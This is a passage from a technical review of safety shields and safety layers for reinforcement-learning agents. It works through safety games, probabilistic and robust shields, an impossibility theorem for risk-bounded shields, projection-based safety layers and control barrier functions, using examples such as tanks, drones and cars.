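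In the package-delivery grid of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the shield has to keep the agent's drone from hitting buildings or a second drone, which the model assumes is trying to cause a collision. The agent received a reward at the destination, a penalty for each violation and a small penalty for each step. In results averaged over five runs, the shielded agent had no violations and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The review attributes the faster learning to the shield taking over the hard part of the task, avoiding the second drone. The guarantee holds for any behaviour of the second drone that the model allows, but it would not hold if that drone could fly further in one step than the model assumes.

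Pranger and Könighofer found the same pattern in their grid with a patrolling adversary. Their shield assumed worst-case behaviour and allowed no risk. The shielded agent soon reached the goal regularly and kept avoiding the adversary.

### How the cost grows with the environment

The backward computation takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. One tank has about 600 states. If one shield has to cover two tanks, for instance because they share a pipe, there are 600² = 360,000 combinations. Three tanks have 216 million, and four have about 130 billion. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods handle environments with billions of states, and real applications may need far more. Pranger and Könighofer's software stores every state individually, which limits it to small environments.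 Users normally have to write the model in a specialised modelling language, although the software generates it automatically for the developers' own grid worlds.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, measured this growth in a column of cars that must keep a distance of more than 0 and less than 200 metres. They tried to compute one central shield for three cars, the first of which was controlled by the environment. They stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, the computation took 78 minutes.

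They then gave each car its own shield, which took 3 seconds to compute for the reduced problem. At first no such shield existed, because in their model a crash brings both cars to a standstill, so a car that is hit from behind can no longer control its distance to the car in front. They solved this by letting each shield assume that the car behind will not cause a crash, which that car's own shield guarantees. One such shield for the full 200 metres took 6.5 seconds to compute, and they reused it for all nine controlled cars in a column of ten. With this method, somebody has to find suitable guarantees by hand, and separate shields may rule out coordinated manoeuvres that a central shield could allow. A single car without a working shield also invalidates the proof for every car ahead of it. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025)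 splits the model in a similar way for agents that see only part of their environment, so that several computers or processors can work on the parts at once.

Continuous variables such as speed are a further difficulty because they have infinitely many values. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) notes that in general no algorithm can compute a safety strategy for infinitely many states. Shield designers therefore usually divide the state space into a grid of cells and solve the game for the cells. The shield then has to treat all states in a cell alike. From a large cell, the same action can lead to many different cells, and the shield must rule it out if any of them is dangerous. If the grid is too coarse, the shield rules out every action in every cell.

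The bouncing ball in *Uppaal Coshy* has two continuous variables, height p and velocity v. Its grid has 1.43 million cells, and the shield took 218 seconds to compute. Replacing the height with the ball's energy, 9.81p + v²/2, reduced the grid to 1,300 cells and the computation time to 5 seconds. The energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, which probably explains why neighbouring states spread out much less.

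The tool's shields are not fully proven safe, however. For complex motion, no algorithm can always determine which cells are reachable from a given cell, so the tool simulates the motion from a few starting points in each cell and records which cells it reaches. If the tool misses a transition, the shield may allow a dangerous action. The researchers tested the ball's shield statistically and saw no failure in 10,000 runs of 120 seconds each. They conclude with 99% confidence that a run has at most a 0.053% probability of failing. This is good evidence of safety, but it is an estimate and applies only to the policy they tested.

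*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) computes the shield while the agent acts, which avoids analysing the whole state space. When a service robot enters a corridor, for example, the shield has until the end of the corridor to analyse the possible turns. It only analyses situations that the robot approaches, so the environment can be large or change. But the computation time has no upper limit, so the robot may have to wait at the junction. The analysis also looks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so the robot can reach a place where every option is risky. A shield computed from the full game would have prevented this.

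### When no safe action exists

Sometimes the algorithm marks every state as dangerous. Suppose the tank's valve had to keep each setting for 50 seconds instead of three. Opening it when the tank held just 1 litre could bring in another 100 litres and flood the tank, while leaving it closed could let the tank run dry. No shield or other controller could guarantee the rule for this tank. The designer learns this before the agent takes its first action, and has to weaken the rule or change the equipment, for instance by installing a larger tank or a valve that can switch more often.

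Shields that check a list of rules at each step, without solving a game in advance, can let an agent reach a state where every action breaks a rule. Suppose a robot must not touch a wall or be in the same place twice within 20 steps. At the end of a dead-end corridor, going forward would break the first rule, and turning back or standing still would break the second. A shield computed from a game would have kept the robot out of the corridor, provided the corridor was in the model.

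In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) call a shield "proper" if it can offer a safe action in every state. They point out that the method of Alshiekh and colleagues ensures this automatically, but only for discrete states and actions. Their own method checks before deployment whether rules about continuous quantities can always be satisfied. If not, the designer has to change the system.

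Rules can pass this check and still allow the harm. To illustrate their notation, Kim and colleagues use a deliberately simple rule for an agent that moves along a line and must never go below position 0. At positions below 1, the agent may not move down by more than 1. The agent can always obey this rule by standing still, but at position 0.5 the rule also allows it to move down by 1, to −0.5.

Even with a correctly computed shield, a system can end up outside the invariant set because the model was wrong or because the system started there. No action is then guaranteed to be safe, so the designer has to choose a fallback in advance. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the least risky action available. The online shield of Könighofer and colleagues has such a fallback built in. It compares each action with the safest one, so it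 always allows at least one action, but the allowed actions may still be very likely to cause harm.

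## Shields that allow a small probability of harm

The tank's shield doesn't account for how likely an outcome is. In a random environment, an absolute shield like this can leave the agent with no permitted actions. Suppose the tank's valve fails to respond to one command in a million. The environment player can then make it fail every time, so an open valve might never close and a closed one might never open. Every state is therefore dangerous, and no shield exists. A designer can get a shield by leaving the fault out of the model, but the safety proof then no longer applies to the real valve.

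For parts that rarely fail, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a compromise in which the model includes the probability of a fault and the shield keeps the probability of a violation low. With 50 litres in the tank, an open valve would have to ignore 25 commands in a row before the tank could overflow. If the faults are independent, the probability of that is 10⁻¹⁵⁰, which is too low for almost any designer to want a shield to intervene.

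### Computing the smallest possible risk

The model is now a Markov decision process with known transition probabilities. Let x_h(s) be the smallest probability, over all policies, of reaching a bad state from state s within h steps. It is 1 if s is bad. With no steps left, it is 0 for every other state. Otherwise

x_h(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x_{h−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The sum is the risk of action a, and the shield allows every action whose risk is at most a threshold ε. The computation time is proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h.

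For example, a drone hovers at the mouth of an alley two cells long, with an open square at the far end. It can enter the alley or take a detour. Only the alley is windy, and each move there has a 5% chance of ending in a crash, whichever way the drone flies. The recursion gives these risks.

| Position | Action | 1 step left | 2 steps left | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | Take the detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
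| Mouth | Enter the alley | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First alley cell | Fly forward | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| First alley cell | Turn back | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second alley cell | Fly out to the square | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second alley cell | Turn back | 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |

Flying forward from the first cell carries a risk of 0.05 on that move and, if the drone survives, another 0.05 on the next, for a total risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. Entering the alley carries a risk of only 0.05, because the recursion takes the minimum and the safest continuation is to turn back at once. With only one step left, entering appears to carry no risk, so the calculation misses the danger if the horizon is too short.

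A very long horizon causes a different problem, because small risks add up. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so if every policy carries a one-in-a-million risk each second, a violation within a year is almost certain. Without a time limit, the shield would block nearly as much as an absolute shield. The review therefore suggests a finite horizon, such as the mission length, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

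### Why a limit on each step does not limit the total

With a threshold of 0.05, the shield lets the drone enter the alley, blocks the way forward and allows it to turn back. When the drone is back at the mouth, entering again carries a risk of 0.05, so the shield allows it. After ten such visits, the probability that the drone has crashed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40%. Every step satisfied the shield's rule because a safe continuation was always available, but the rule did not require the agent to take it.

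*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* discusses this weakness using an example in which the probability of a violation within four steps must be at most 0.1, which allows the agent to take a certain risky action once. A shield could allow the action whenever safe behaviour afterwards would still meet the limit, but then the agent can take it at every step. The shield could instead allow the action only if the agent has not taken it before. A shield could also forbid the action entirely, which in other models would leave the agent with no available actions.

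The review favors the rule without memory, arguing that shields with memory restrict the agent because of past risks that did no harm, and that they tend to be conservative and hard to compute. A drone that has just left the alley is indeed in no more danger than one that never entered it. But someone who has promised that at most 5% of flights will end in a crash needs a limit on the crash risk over the whole flight, and the rule without memory does not provide one.

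The δ-shield has the same weakness. Like the online shield of the previous section, it compares an action with the safest alternative instead of a fixed threshold. Let V_min(s) be the smallest achievable probability of a violation from state s, and Q_min(s, a) the same probability if the agent first takes action a. For a chosen δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows a if

δ · Q_min(s, a) ≤ V_min(s)

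With δ = 0.5, the shield allows any action that at most doubles the unavoidable risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give an example whose numbers fit a drone on a three-stage route. The first two stages each offer a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash, and the last stage has an unavoidable 10% chance. At either shortcut, the total risk from there on is 0.1 if the drone makes only the safest choices, and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 if it takes that shortcut and then makes the safest choices. Since 0.19 is less than twice 0.1, the shield allows both shortcuts. A drone that takes both crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is above the example's limit of 0.2. With 20 shortcuts instead of two, the shield would still allow all of them, and a drone that took them all would crash with probability 0.89.

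Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and every limit on the probability of harm strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which the δ-shield lets the agent exceed the limit. The ratio also makes the shield too strict when the safest action has no risk, because it then blocks every action with any risk, and too lenient when the safest action is already risky. For example, if the safest action has a 40% risk, the shield allows one with 80%.

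### The impossibility theorem

A shield with memory can track the risks the agent has already taken. Heck and colleagues prove that even such a shield cannot, in general, have both strong safety and strong permissiveness. Strong safety means that every policy, once shielded, keeps the probability of a violation within the limit. Strong permissiveness means that the shield never changes a policy that already meets the limit. An absolute shield has both properties when the limit is 0.

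For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with five states in which no shield can allow every policy within the limit and block every policy that exceeds it. In the version with a limit of 0.5, a fair coin toss sends the agent to the left or right room. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, which always leads to the bad state. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room, whether left or right, has a violation probability of 0.5, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms has a violation probability of 1.

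Suppose the agent is in the left room and proposes the fatal action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the policy that takes the fatal action only in the left room, and that policy is safe. If the shield allows it, the shield has to block the fatal action in the right room, or the policy that takes it in both rooms would get through. But then the shield interferes with the policy that takes the fatal action only in the right room, which is also a safe policy.

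The right decision depends on what the agent would have done in the other room, but the shield receives only the history of this run and the proposed action. The limit on the probability of harm applies across all the runs that could have happened. A faster computer or a more exact model would not provide the missing information.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield therefore has to assume how the agent would have acted on the branches that the run did not take. Heck and colleagues construct an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible, and a pessimistic one, which assumes the most dangerous behaviour.

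The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken. For each step k, it adds

Pr(history up to k) · (Q_min(s_k, a_k) − V_min(s_k))

and it allows an action as long as the total stays within the limit minus V_min of the starting state. On the three-stage route, the unavoidable risk is 0.1, so the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09 of it, and the shield allows it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, which is too much, so the shield blocks it. The drone's total risk is 0.19, within the limit.

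The pessimistic shield starts from the worst case, 0.271, and blocks risky actions until safer actions have brought the worst case below the limit. Blocking the first shortcut lowers the worst case to 0.19, so the shield allows the second. Both shields work well on this route because each stage leads to only one next stage, apart from a crash. They fail in opposite ways in the two-room example.

| Shield | Fatal action in the two rooms | Total risk | Policies that it leaves unchanged |
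|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Allows it in both | Can exceed the limit (here 1 instead of 0.5) | Every safe policy |
| Pessimistic | Allows it in neither | Never exceeds the limit | Those whose choices so far no unsafe policy would share |
| Saturated | Allows it in one | Never exceeds the limit | A set that nobody can enlarge without breaking the limit |

The optimistic shield does give a weaker form of safety, in that for any single run, some safe policy could have made the same choices. This may be of little use, since every run in the example ends in the bad state.

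A saturated shield divides the allowance between the two rooms arbitrarily. It may give all of it to the left room or split it, for example by allowing the fatal action with a probability of up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. A model usually has many saturated shields, and none of them allows everything that another one does. Which one is best depends on the agent's task.

Heck and colleagues know of no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly, but they can approach one using records of the agent's behaviour. Their method starts with the absolute shield and goes through the recorded choices one at a time, allowing each choice if the worst policy under the enlarged shield would still meet the limit. Every shield along the way is therefore safe. The order matters because an unimportant choice added early can use up the permitted risk that a useful one needs later.

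The method also works during operation, starting with no records, as long as the shield changes only between runs. Updating it after every step would be unsafe, even though each intermediate shield is safe. In the example, the shield would start to allow the fatal action in whichever room, left or right, the run reached. Allowing it in only one of the rooms is acceptable, but updating this way would lead to a violation in every run.

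The researchers tested their shields on a corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone deliveries, with 15 to about 87,000 states. They combined each with three agents (a greedy one that ignores safety, a timid one and one that acts at random) and three limits. Some results follow, giving the probability of a violation and then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The additive δ-shield limits the increase in risk instead of the ratio.

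| Model and agent | Limit | Risk without a shield | Absolute shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield built during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 84% |
| Smaller drone model, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% |
| Smaller drone model, timid | 0.2 | 0.014 | 0; 55% | 0.014; 100% | 0.009; 81% |
| Smaller drone model, random | 0.05 | 0.962 | 0; 72% | 0.052; 84% | 0.000; 72% |

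The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations, and in the power-management problem it never intervened. The shields that Heck and colleagues built from behaviour kept to the limit and were usually less restrictive than the absolute shield, with exceptions such as the random drone. To guarantee the limit, the shield built during operation blocked about a fifth of the timid drone's actions, even though that drone was far below the limit without any shield. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the absolute one, and the optimistic shield did no better than the additive δ-shield.

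The computational overhead is moderate for models of this size. The shield built during operation was the slowest but handled at least 700 queries per second, and no shield needed more than 500 MB of additional memory. With recorded behaviour, most shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 additions. All of these shields require a complete and correct model of the transition probabilities.

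### Wind and slippery tiles

The amount of risk a shield allows also affects what the agent learns to do. In the wind experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone has to deliver a package without hitting a building, and the wind has a 5% chance of displacing it in every cell. The shields used a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest route, which runs through a narrow gap close to the buildings. With a threshold of 0, it learned to fly around a building instead. The shields with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes during training, but the drone learned fastest and earned the highest rewards with the two shields that allowed some risk. Forbidding all risk made the task longer, and without a shield the drone explored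 routes that were not worth trying.

Pranger and Könighofer tried thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in their grid with slippery tiles next to lava, where the agent slips in the direction of a tile's tilt with a probability of 0.1. How far the shield kept the agent from the lava depended on the threshold, probably because two slips in a row have a probability of about 0.01 and three about 0.001. With either shield, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times.

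They describe the threshold as something the shield provably enforces. This is true of the risk of each action, as computed from the model. It does not mean that at most 1% of runs end in the lava, because their shield has no memory and an agent can take a 1% risk repeatedly, like the drone at the alley. The small number of falls is therefore an experimental result. (A threshold of 0 avoids the problem, since any number of risks of zero still add up to zero.)

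### When the probabilities come from data

The shields described so far assume that the transition probabilities are known. Usually they have to be estimated from observations, most simply by using the observed frequencies. If an action has led to no crash in 20 attempts, its estimated crash probability is 0 and the shield allows it. But even if the true probability is 5%, there is about a 36% chance of seeing no crash in 20 independent attempts.

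*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each estimated probability with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. After 20 attempts without a crash, a 95% interval for the crash probability runs from 0 to about 0.17. After 1,000 such attempts, its upper end falls to 0.004. All the intervals have to be correct at once, so each needs a much higher confidence than the model as a whole. For a model with 1,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, the upper end after 1,000 attempts is about 0.011.

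The shield then treats the environment as an opponent, as in a safety game, except that the opponent chooses probabilities from the intervals instead of outcomes. This gives a worst-case risk for each action. The shield guarantees that the probability of a violation stays below the allowed threshold if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which they do with a confidence of, say, at least 95%. The intervals shrink as the number of samples grows, and in the limit of infinitely many samples, the shield restricts the agent no more than a shield with the true model would.

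They also prove, under mild assumptions, that every safe policy can get through their shield. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the agent in their method supplies both an action and a division of a violation budget among the possible next states. In the example with the two rooms, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5 and could assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts the division. It will then allow the fatal action on the left and block it on the right. An agent that prefers to take the fatal action on the right can assign 0 to the left room and 1 to the right. The agent divides the budget before the coin toss, which gives the shield information it otherwise lacks.

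Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shields with one based on observed frequencies, using variants of a media-streaming problem, a grid world and Pac-Man. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The frequency-based shield earned high rewards but often missed the required level of safety with small and moderate samples. The robust shields met it throughout. With few samples, they reduced the agent's reward somewhat, and in one version of Pac-Man the intervals were at first so wide that no shield existed. Each measurement of safety used only 15 test episodes with three random seeds, which is too few to detect rare violations, so confidence in these shields has to come from the theorem.

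The samples are hard to collect because the method needs data on every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. The experiments got this data from a simulator. On a real tank, somebody would have to open the valve at 97 litres many times to find out how often the tank overflows. A fixed set of records from normal operation avoids this, but it will contain few or no dangerous actions. For an action that never occurs in the records, the interval runs from 0 to 1, so the worst case can be a certain violation. A robust shield would then generally block the action, even if it is harmless. No number of samples can show that an outcome never happens, so the user must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for each one.

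*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) makes the opposite choice about untried actions and allows them, because otherwise the agent could not explore. The shield starts without a model. During training, an algorithm builds an automaton from the agent's experience and regularly updates the shield. The algorithm treats two situations as alike only if a long enough stretch of experience supports this, and these matches let the shield block actions in situations the agent has not met before. In experiments, the method significantly reduced undesired events, but some accidents are part of the design because the shield has to learn from them.

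### Backup policies and a budget for each step

Dividing a budget among all possible next states makes the agent's choices complicated. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides it among time steps instead. The method trains two policies at once. A task policy pursues the reward, and a backup policy learns to avoid violations. At step t, the shield allows the task policy's action if following the backup policy from then on would keep the probability of a violation below a small limit ε_t. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The limits ε_t must add up to no more than the total budget ε.

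This sum solves the problem of the alley. Dividing a total limit of 0.05 evenly over a flight of 100 steps allows a risk of 0.0005 per step, so the drone can never enter the alley, even though a single visit would fit within the total. For runs of unlimited length, the researchers suggest the series ε_t = 6ε/((t+1)²π²), which adds up to ε. With ε = 0.05, it allows a risk of 0.03 at the first step but only 0.0003 at the tenth, regardless of when the agent needs to take a risk. A less wasteful scheme subtracts only each step's immediate risk from the total and carries the rest forward.

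The theorem requires the backup policy's own risk at the start to be below ε. This condition does not appear to be enough. Suppose every first action has a 4% risk and the agent can later take an optional risk of 2.4%. Let ε be 0.05, with a limit of 0.025 for each of the two steps. The shield uses the backup policy for the first step, because 4% is above the limit, and then allows the optional risk, because 2.4% is below it. The total risk is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.024, or about 6.3%, which exceeds ε. A careful designer would subtract the unavoidable risk from ε before dividing it between the steps.

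The strength of the guarantee that Goodall and Belardinelli claim depends on how the shield obtains the risks.

| Version | Source of the risks | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known transition probabilities | Certain for the model, from the first step of training |
| Model-based | Frequencies observed so far | High confidence, after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | Risk estimates that the agent updates as it goes | Only in the limit of endless training |
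| Deep learning | Simulated futures from a neural network | Empirical, unless the network is accurate enough |

"Certain" here describes the limit on the probability of a violation, and violations can still happen. The number of visits the model-based version needs grows with (H/ε′)² · |S|, where H is the number of steps within which danger must become apparent, ε′ is a tolerance below the limit for each step, and |S| is the number of states. With 10 steps, a tolerance of 0.01 and 100 states, this factor alone is 100 million for every action in every state. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but hardly any project could collect that much data.

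In small environments, the versions with learned risks mostly reached the required safety, and deviated from it mainly where there were many states. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their exact version with ProbShield, an earlier shield that divides the budget among next states and also needs the true model. Both shields met the limits within statistical error in four environments, but the agent with Goodall and Belardinelli's simpler shield earned more reward in all of them (for example, 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world). ProbShield allows better policies in theory, but the agent has to find them among many more choices.

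The deep learning version was tested on *Seaquest* and a set of simulated robot tasks. In *Seaquest*, its agent scored higher than agents trained with comparable methods and rarely broke either of the two rules. One rule required the agent to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and avoid enemies. Following this rule is close to playing well, and an agent without any safety method also rarely broke it. The other rule, to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, was a better test.

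### Rating whole manoeuvres

A shield can also look further ahead by evaluating manoeuvres instead of single actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to options, which are fixed behaviours of several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. Logical rules give the probability that each action is safe, for example by checking whether there is a pedestrian in the next cell. A safety critic learns from experience to predict the probability that every step of an option will be safe. It does not need a model of how the environment changes.

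The method multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by that option's predicted safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It does not block any option outright. Suppose the agent chooses an option with a predicted safety of 10% nine times out of ten, and a perfectly safe one otherwise. The new weights are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the agent still chooses the dangerous option 47% of the time. The agent should learn to prefer the safe option, but the method sets no limit on the probability of a violation.

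The evidence for the new method's safety therefore comes from experiments, which used a simulated town where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On a small map, the agent's vehicle repeated its previous action with probability 0.3, so it could not always brake or turn in time. Compared with a shield that rated single actions, the new method reduced violations by 75% when the critic learned alongside the agent, and by 98% when the critic had learned beforehand. On a larger map, some of the other agents also had few violations, but they never learned to reach the goal.

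These results depend on correct rules, noise-free sensors and options designed in advance. Each prediction covers only the time until its option ends, so an option that ends safely at an intersection gets a perfect rating even if every road out of it is dangerous.

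## Correcting continuous actions before a limit is reached

The shields in the last two sections choose from a list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve. A throttle or a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a shield cannot check every option. Safety layers for such actions usually replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, a method called projection. This requires predicting how each action will affect the monitored quantity.

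### Looking one step ahead

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn this prediction from data. If c(s) is the monitored quantity in state s, their model predicts that after action a it will be

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

The sensitivity g(s) is the change in the reading per unit of action. A small neural network computes it from the state. If the action has several components, such as two thrusters, g(s) has one number for each.

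The layer then solves a small optimisation problem. Given the agent's proposal μ and an upper bound C, it finds the action a that minimises ½‖a − μ‖² while keeping c(s) + g · a at or below C. Because the prediction is a straight line in a, the solution takes only a few arithmetic operations:

λ = max(0, (g · μ + c(s) − C) / (g · g))

a = μ − λg

The numerator is how far the predicted reading exceeds the bound. If there is no excess, λ is 0 and the layer leaves the proposed action unchanged. Otherwise, the layer changes the action just enough to bring the predicted reading down to the bound.

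Suppose the reading is 0.85, the bound is 0.9, the sensitivity is 0.1 and the agent proposes an action of 1. The predicted reading is 0.95, which is 0.05 above the bound. This gives λ = 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, so the layer changes the action to 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which lowers the predicted reading to 0.9.

But if the true sensitivity is 0.2, an action of 0.5 raises the reading to 0.95. This is lower than the 1.05 the agent would have reached without the layer, but still above the bound.

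### Zero violations in four tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in four simulated tasks. In two, the agent sets a ball's velocity to move it towards a changing target, either along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it controls a spaceship's thrust to steer it to a target, either between two parallel walls or inside a diamond-shaped arena. An episode ends if the ball leaves its region or the spaceship's bow touches a wall.

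They ran each task with ten random seeds and interleaved training with test episodes. With the safety layer, no test episode ended in a violation. For comparison, they trained agents with a penalty for coming too close to a boundary, and tried six widths for the penalised strip. With every width, a significant share of the episodes ended in violations. The best width differed between tasks without a clear pattern, so a designer could not have chosen it in advance.

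These results depend on safety margins that the researchers set by hand. The ball may move between 0 and 1, but the layer used bounds of 0.1 and 0.9. For the spaceship, they left a gap of 0.05 at each wall of a corridor of width 1. With a margin like the ball's, the reading of 0.95 in the example above would exceed the layer's bound without causing a collision.

The count of zero also excludes violations during data collection. To train the sensitivity model, the researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode early when the agent broke a limit. They suggest that on a real cooling system, this limit could be set cautiously, with an existing controller taking over when it is reached. When the agent instead repeated one random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate on average but the safety layer worked less well, so a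 low prediction error alone does not show that the layer is safe.

The paper proves, under two assumptions, that the formula solves the optimisation problem, but it does not prove that the system stays within its limits.

- At most one constraint requires a correction at a time. Suppose a ball in a corner has both coordinates at 0.85, with bounds of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.1, and the agent proposes (1, 1). The formula corrects only one coordinate, giving (0.5, 1), and the other rises to 0.95. Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no problems in their tasks. They also suggest treating the distance to the nearest of several walls as a single quantity.
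- A feasible correction exists. The formula contains no limits on the action itself. With a reading of 0.95, a bound of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.02, it outputs −2.5. If the thruster only goes down to −1, the reading stays above the bound at 0.93.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* extends the layer to several agents and proposes a way to handle cases where the correction problem has no solution.

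The system can stay safe only if the effects of an action are also short-term, so that changing the action in one or a few steps can still prevent a violation. Dalal and colleagues argue that this holds for many physical systems if the bounds leave enough slack. The slack needed depends on the system's momentum.

### Why one step is not enough for a moving car

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². It needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If a safety layer intervenes only when the car is 2 m from the wall, stopping would require a deceleration of 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 m/s², five times what the brakes can deliver. Even with full braking from that point, the car hits the wall at about 8.9 m/s.

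A one-step prediction gives hardly any warning. The car travels 1 m in each 0.1 s step, and full braking shortens that distance by only 2.5 cm. If the car is 2.5 m from the wall and the bound is 2 m, it would have to decelerate at 100 m/s² to respect the bound at the next step.

Another weakness of Dalal and colleagues' linear model is that it predicts no change in the reading for an action of 0, although a car that neither brakes nor accelerates keeps approaching the wall. The model suits the ball, which practically stops when the agent sets its velocity to 0. The spaceship drifts, but damping in the simulation slows it, and the gap of 0.05 was evidently wide enough to absorb the remaining drift.

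A better monitored quantity takes the speed into account. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the strongest available braking, let

h = d − v² / (2b)

Here h is the distance to the wall that would remain if the car braked fully from now on. At 10 m/s and 12 m from the wall, h is 2 m. At 20 m/s and the same distance, h is −28 m, and braking cannot prevent a crash. A layer that keeps h at or above 0 prevents the car from hitting the wall.

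### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is at least 0 on the set the system must stay in and negative everywhere else, and some available action can always keep h from falling too fast. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem by Nagumo from the 1940s. Under this theorem, a system stays in the set if and only if h does not decrease at the boundary, where h = 0. This condition applies only at the boundary, so it does not specify how a controller should approach the boundary. An early extension required that h never decrease anywhere. For the car, this would mean braking fully even with a kilometre of free road ahead.

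The modern definition lets h fall, but more slowly the closer it is to 0. In its simplest form, with a constant α > 0, there must always be an action for which

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

To see why this keeps the system inside, multiply h by e^(αt). The rate of change of the product is e^(αt) × (rate of change of h + αh), and the condition makes the term in brackets at least 0. The product therefore never decreases, so

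h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−αt)

If h starts at or above 0, it can approach 0 but never fall below it. The full theorem allows other increasing functions in place of αh. It also requires that the controller responds smoothly enough to changes in the state and that the slope of h is not zero at the boundary.

The plain distance d doesn't work as a barrier function for the car. Its rate of change is −v, which contains no acceleration, so no action can change it at that instant. For h = d − v² / (2b), an acceleration u gives

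rate of change of h = −v − (v / b) · u

With full braking, u = −b, the two terms cancel and h stays constant, so the condition can always be met while h is at or above 0. Solving the condition for u gives the limit on the acceleration the layer may allow, u ≤ b(αh / v − 1). At 10 m/s, this limit is as follows.

| Distance to the wall | h | Limit with α = 1 per second | Limit with α = 5 per second |
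|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² | 45 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | 20 m/s² |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 m | −4 m/s² | 0 |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

A small α makes the layer brake early and gently, while a large α means it doesn't intervene until shortly before the limit. The proof holds for both, but it assumes that the controller reacts continuously. With α = 5, the car can coast until it is 12 m from the wall, and it covers the next 2 m in about 0.2 s. A controller that updates twice a second might not act at all in that time.

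Ames and colleagues replace the agent's proposed action with the closest action that satisfies the condition. The layer of Dalal and colleagues solves the same kind of optimisation problem, and this one also has a closed-form solution when there is a single constraint and no limits on the action. Unlike the constraint in that layer, the condition includes the motion that continues without any action.

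The condition also has a useful effect outside the safe set. There h is negative, so the condition requires it to rise, which brings a system back after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. But the actuators have to be strong enough. At 10 m/s and 8 m from the wall, h is −2 m, and full braking can only keep it there, so the car would need another 2 m of road behind the wall. For systems with steady disturbances, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control (2016)* gives conditions under which the system stays in a somewhat larger set. A designer can then place the boundary far enough from the hazard that the larger set is still safe. (Errors in the readings need separate treatment.)

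### Computing the safe set

The car's h comes from a formula for braking distance. Most systems have no known formula of this kind, and the limits alone may define a set that no controller can stay in. Reachability analysis uses the equations of motion to compute a set that a controller can stay in. It finds and excludes all states from which a violation is unavoidable, which makes it the continuous counterpart of the backward search for the tank.

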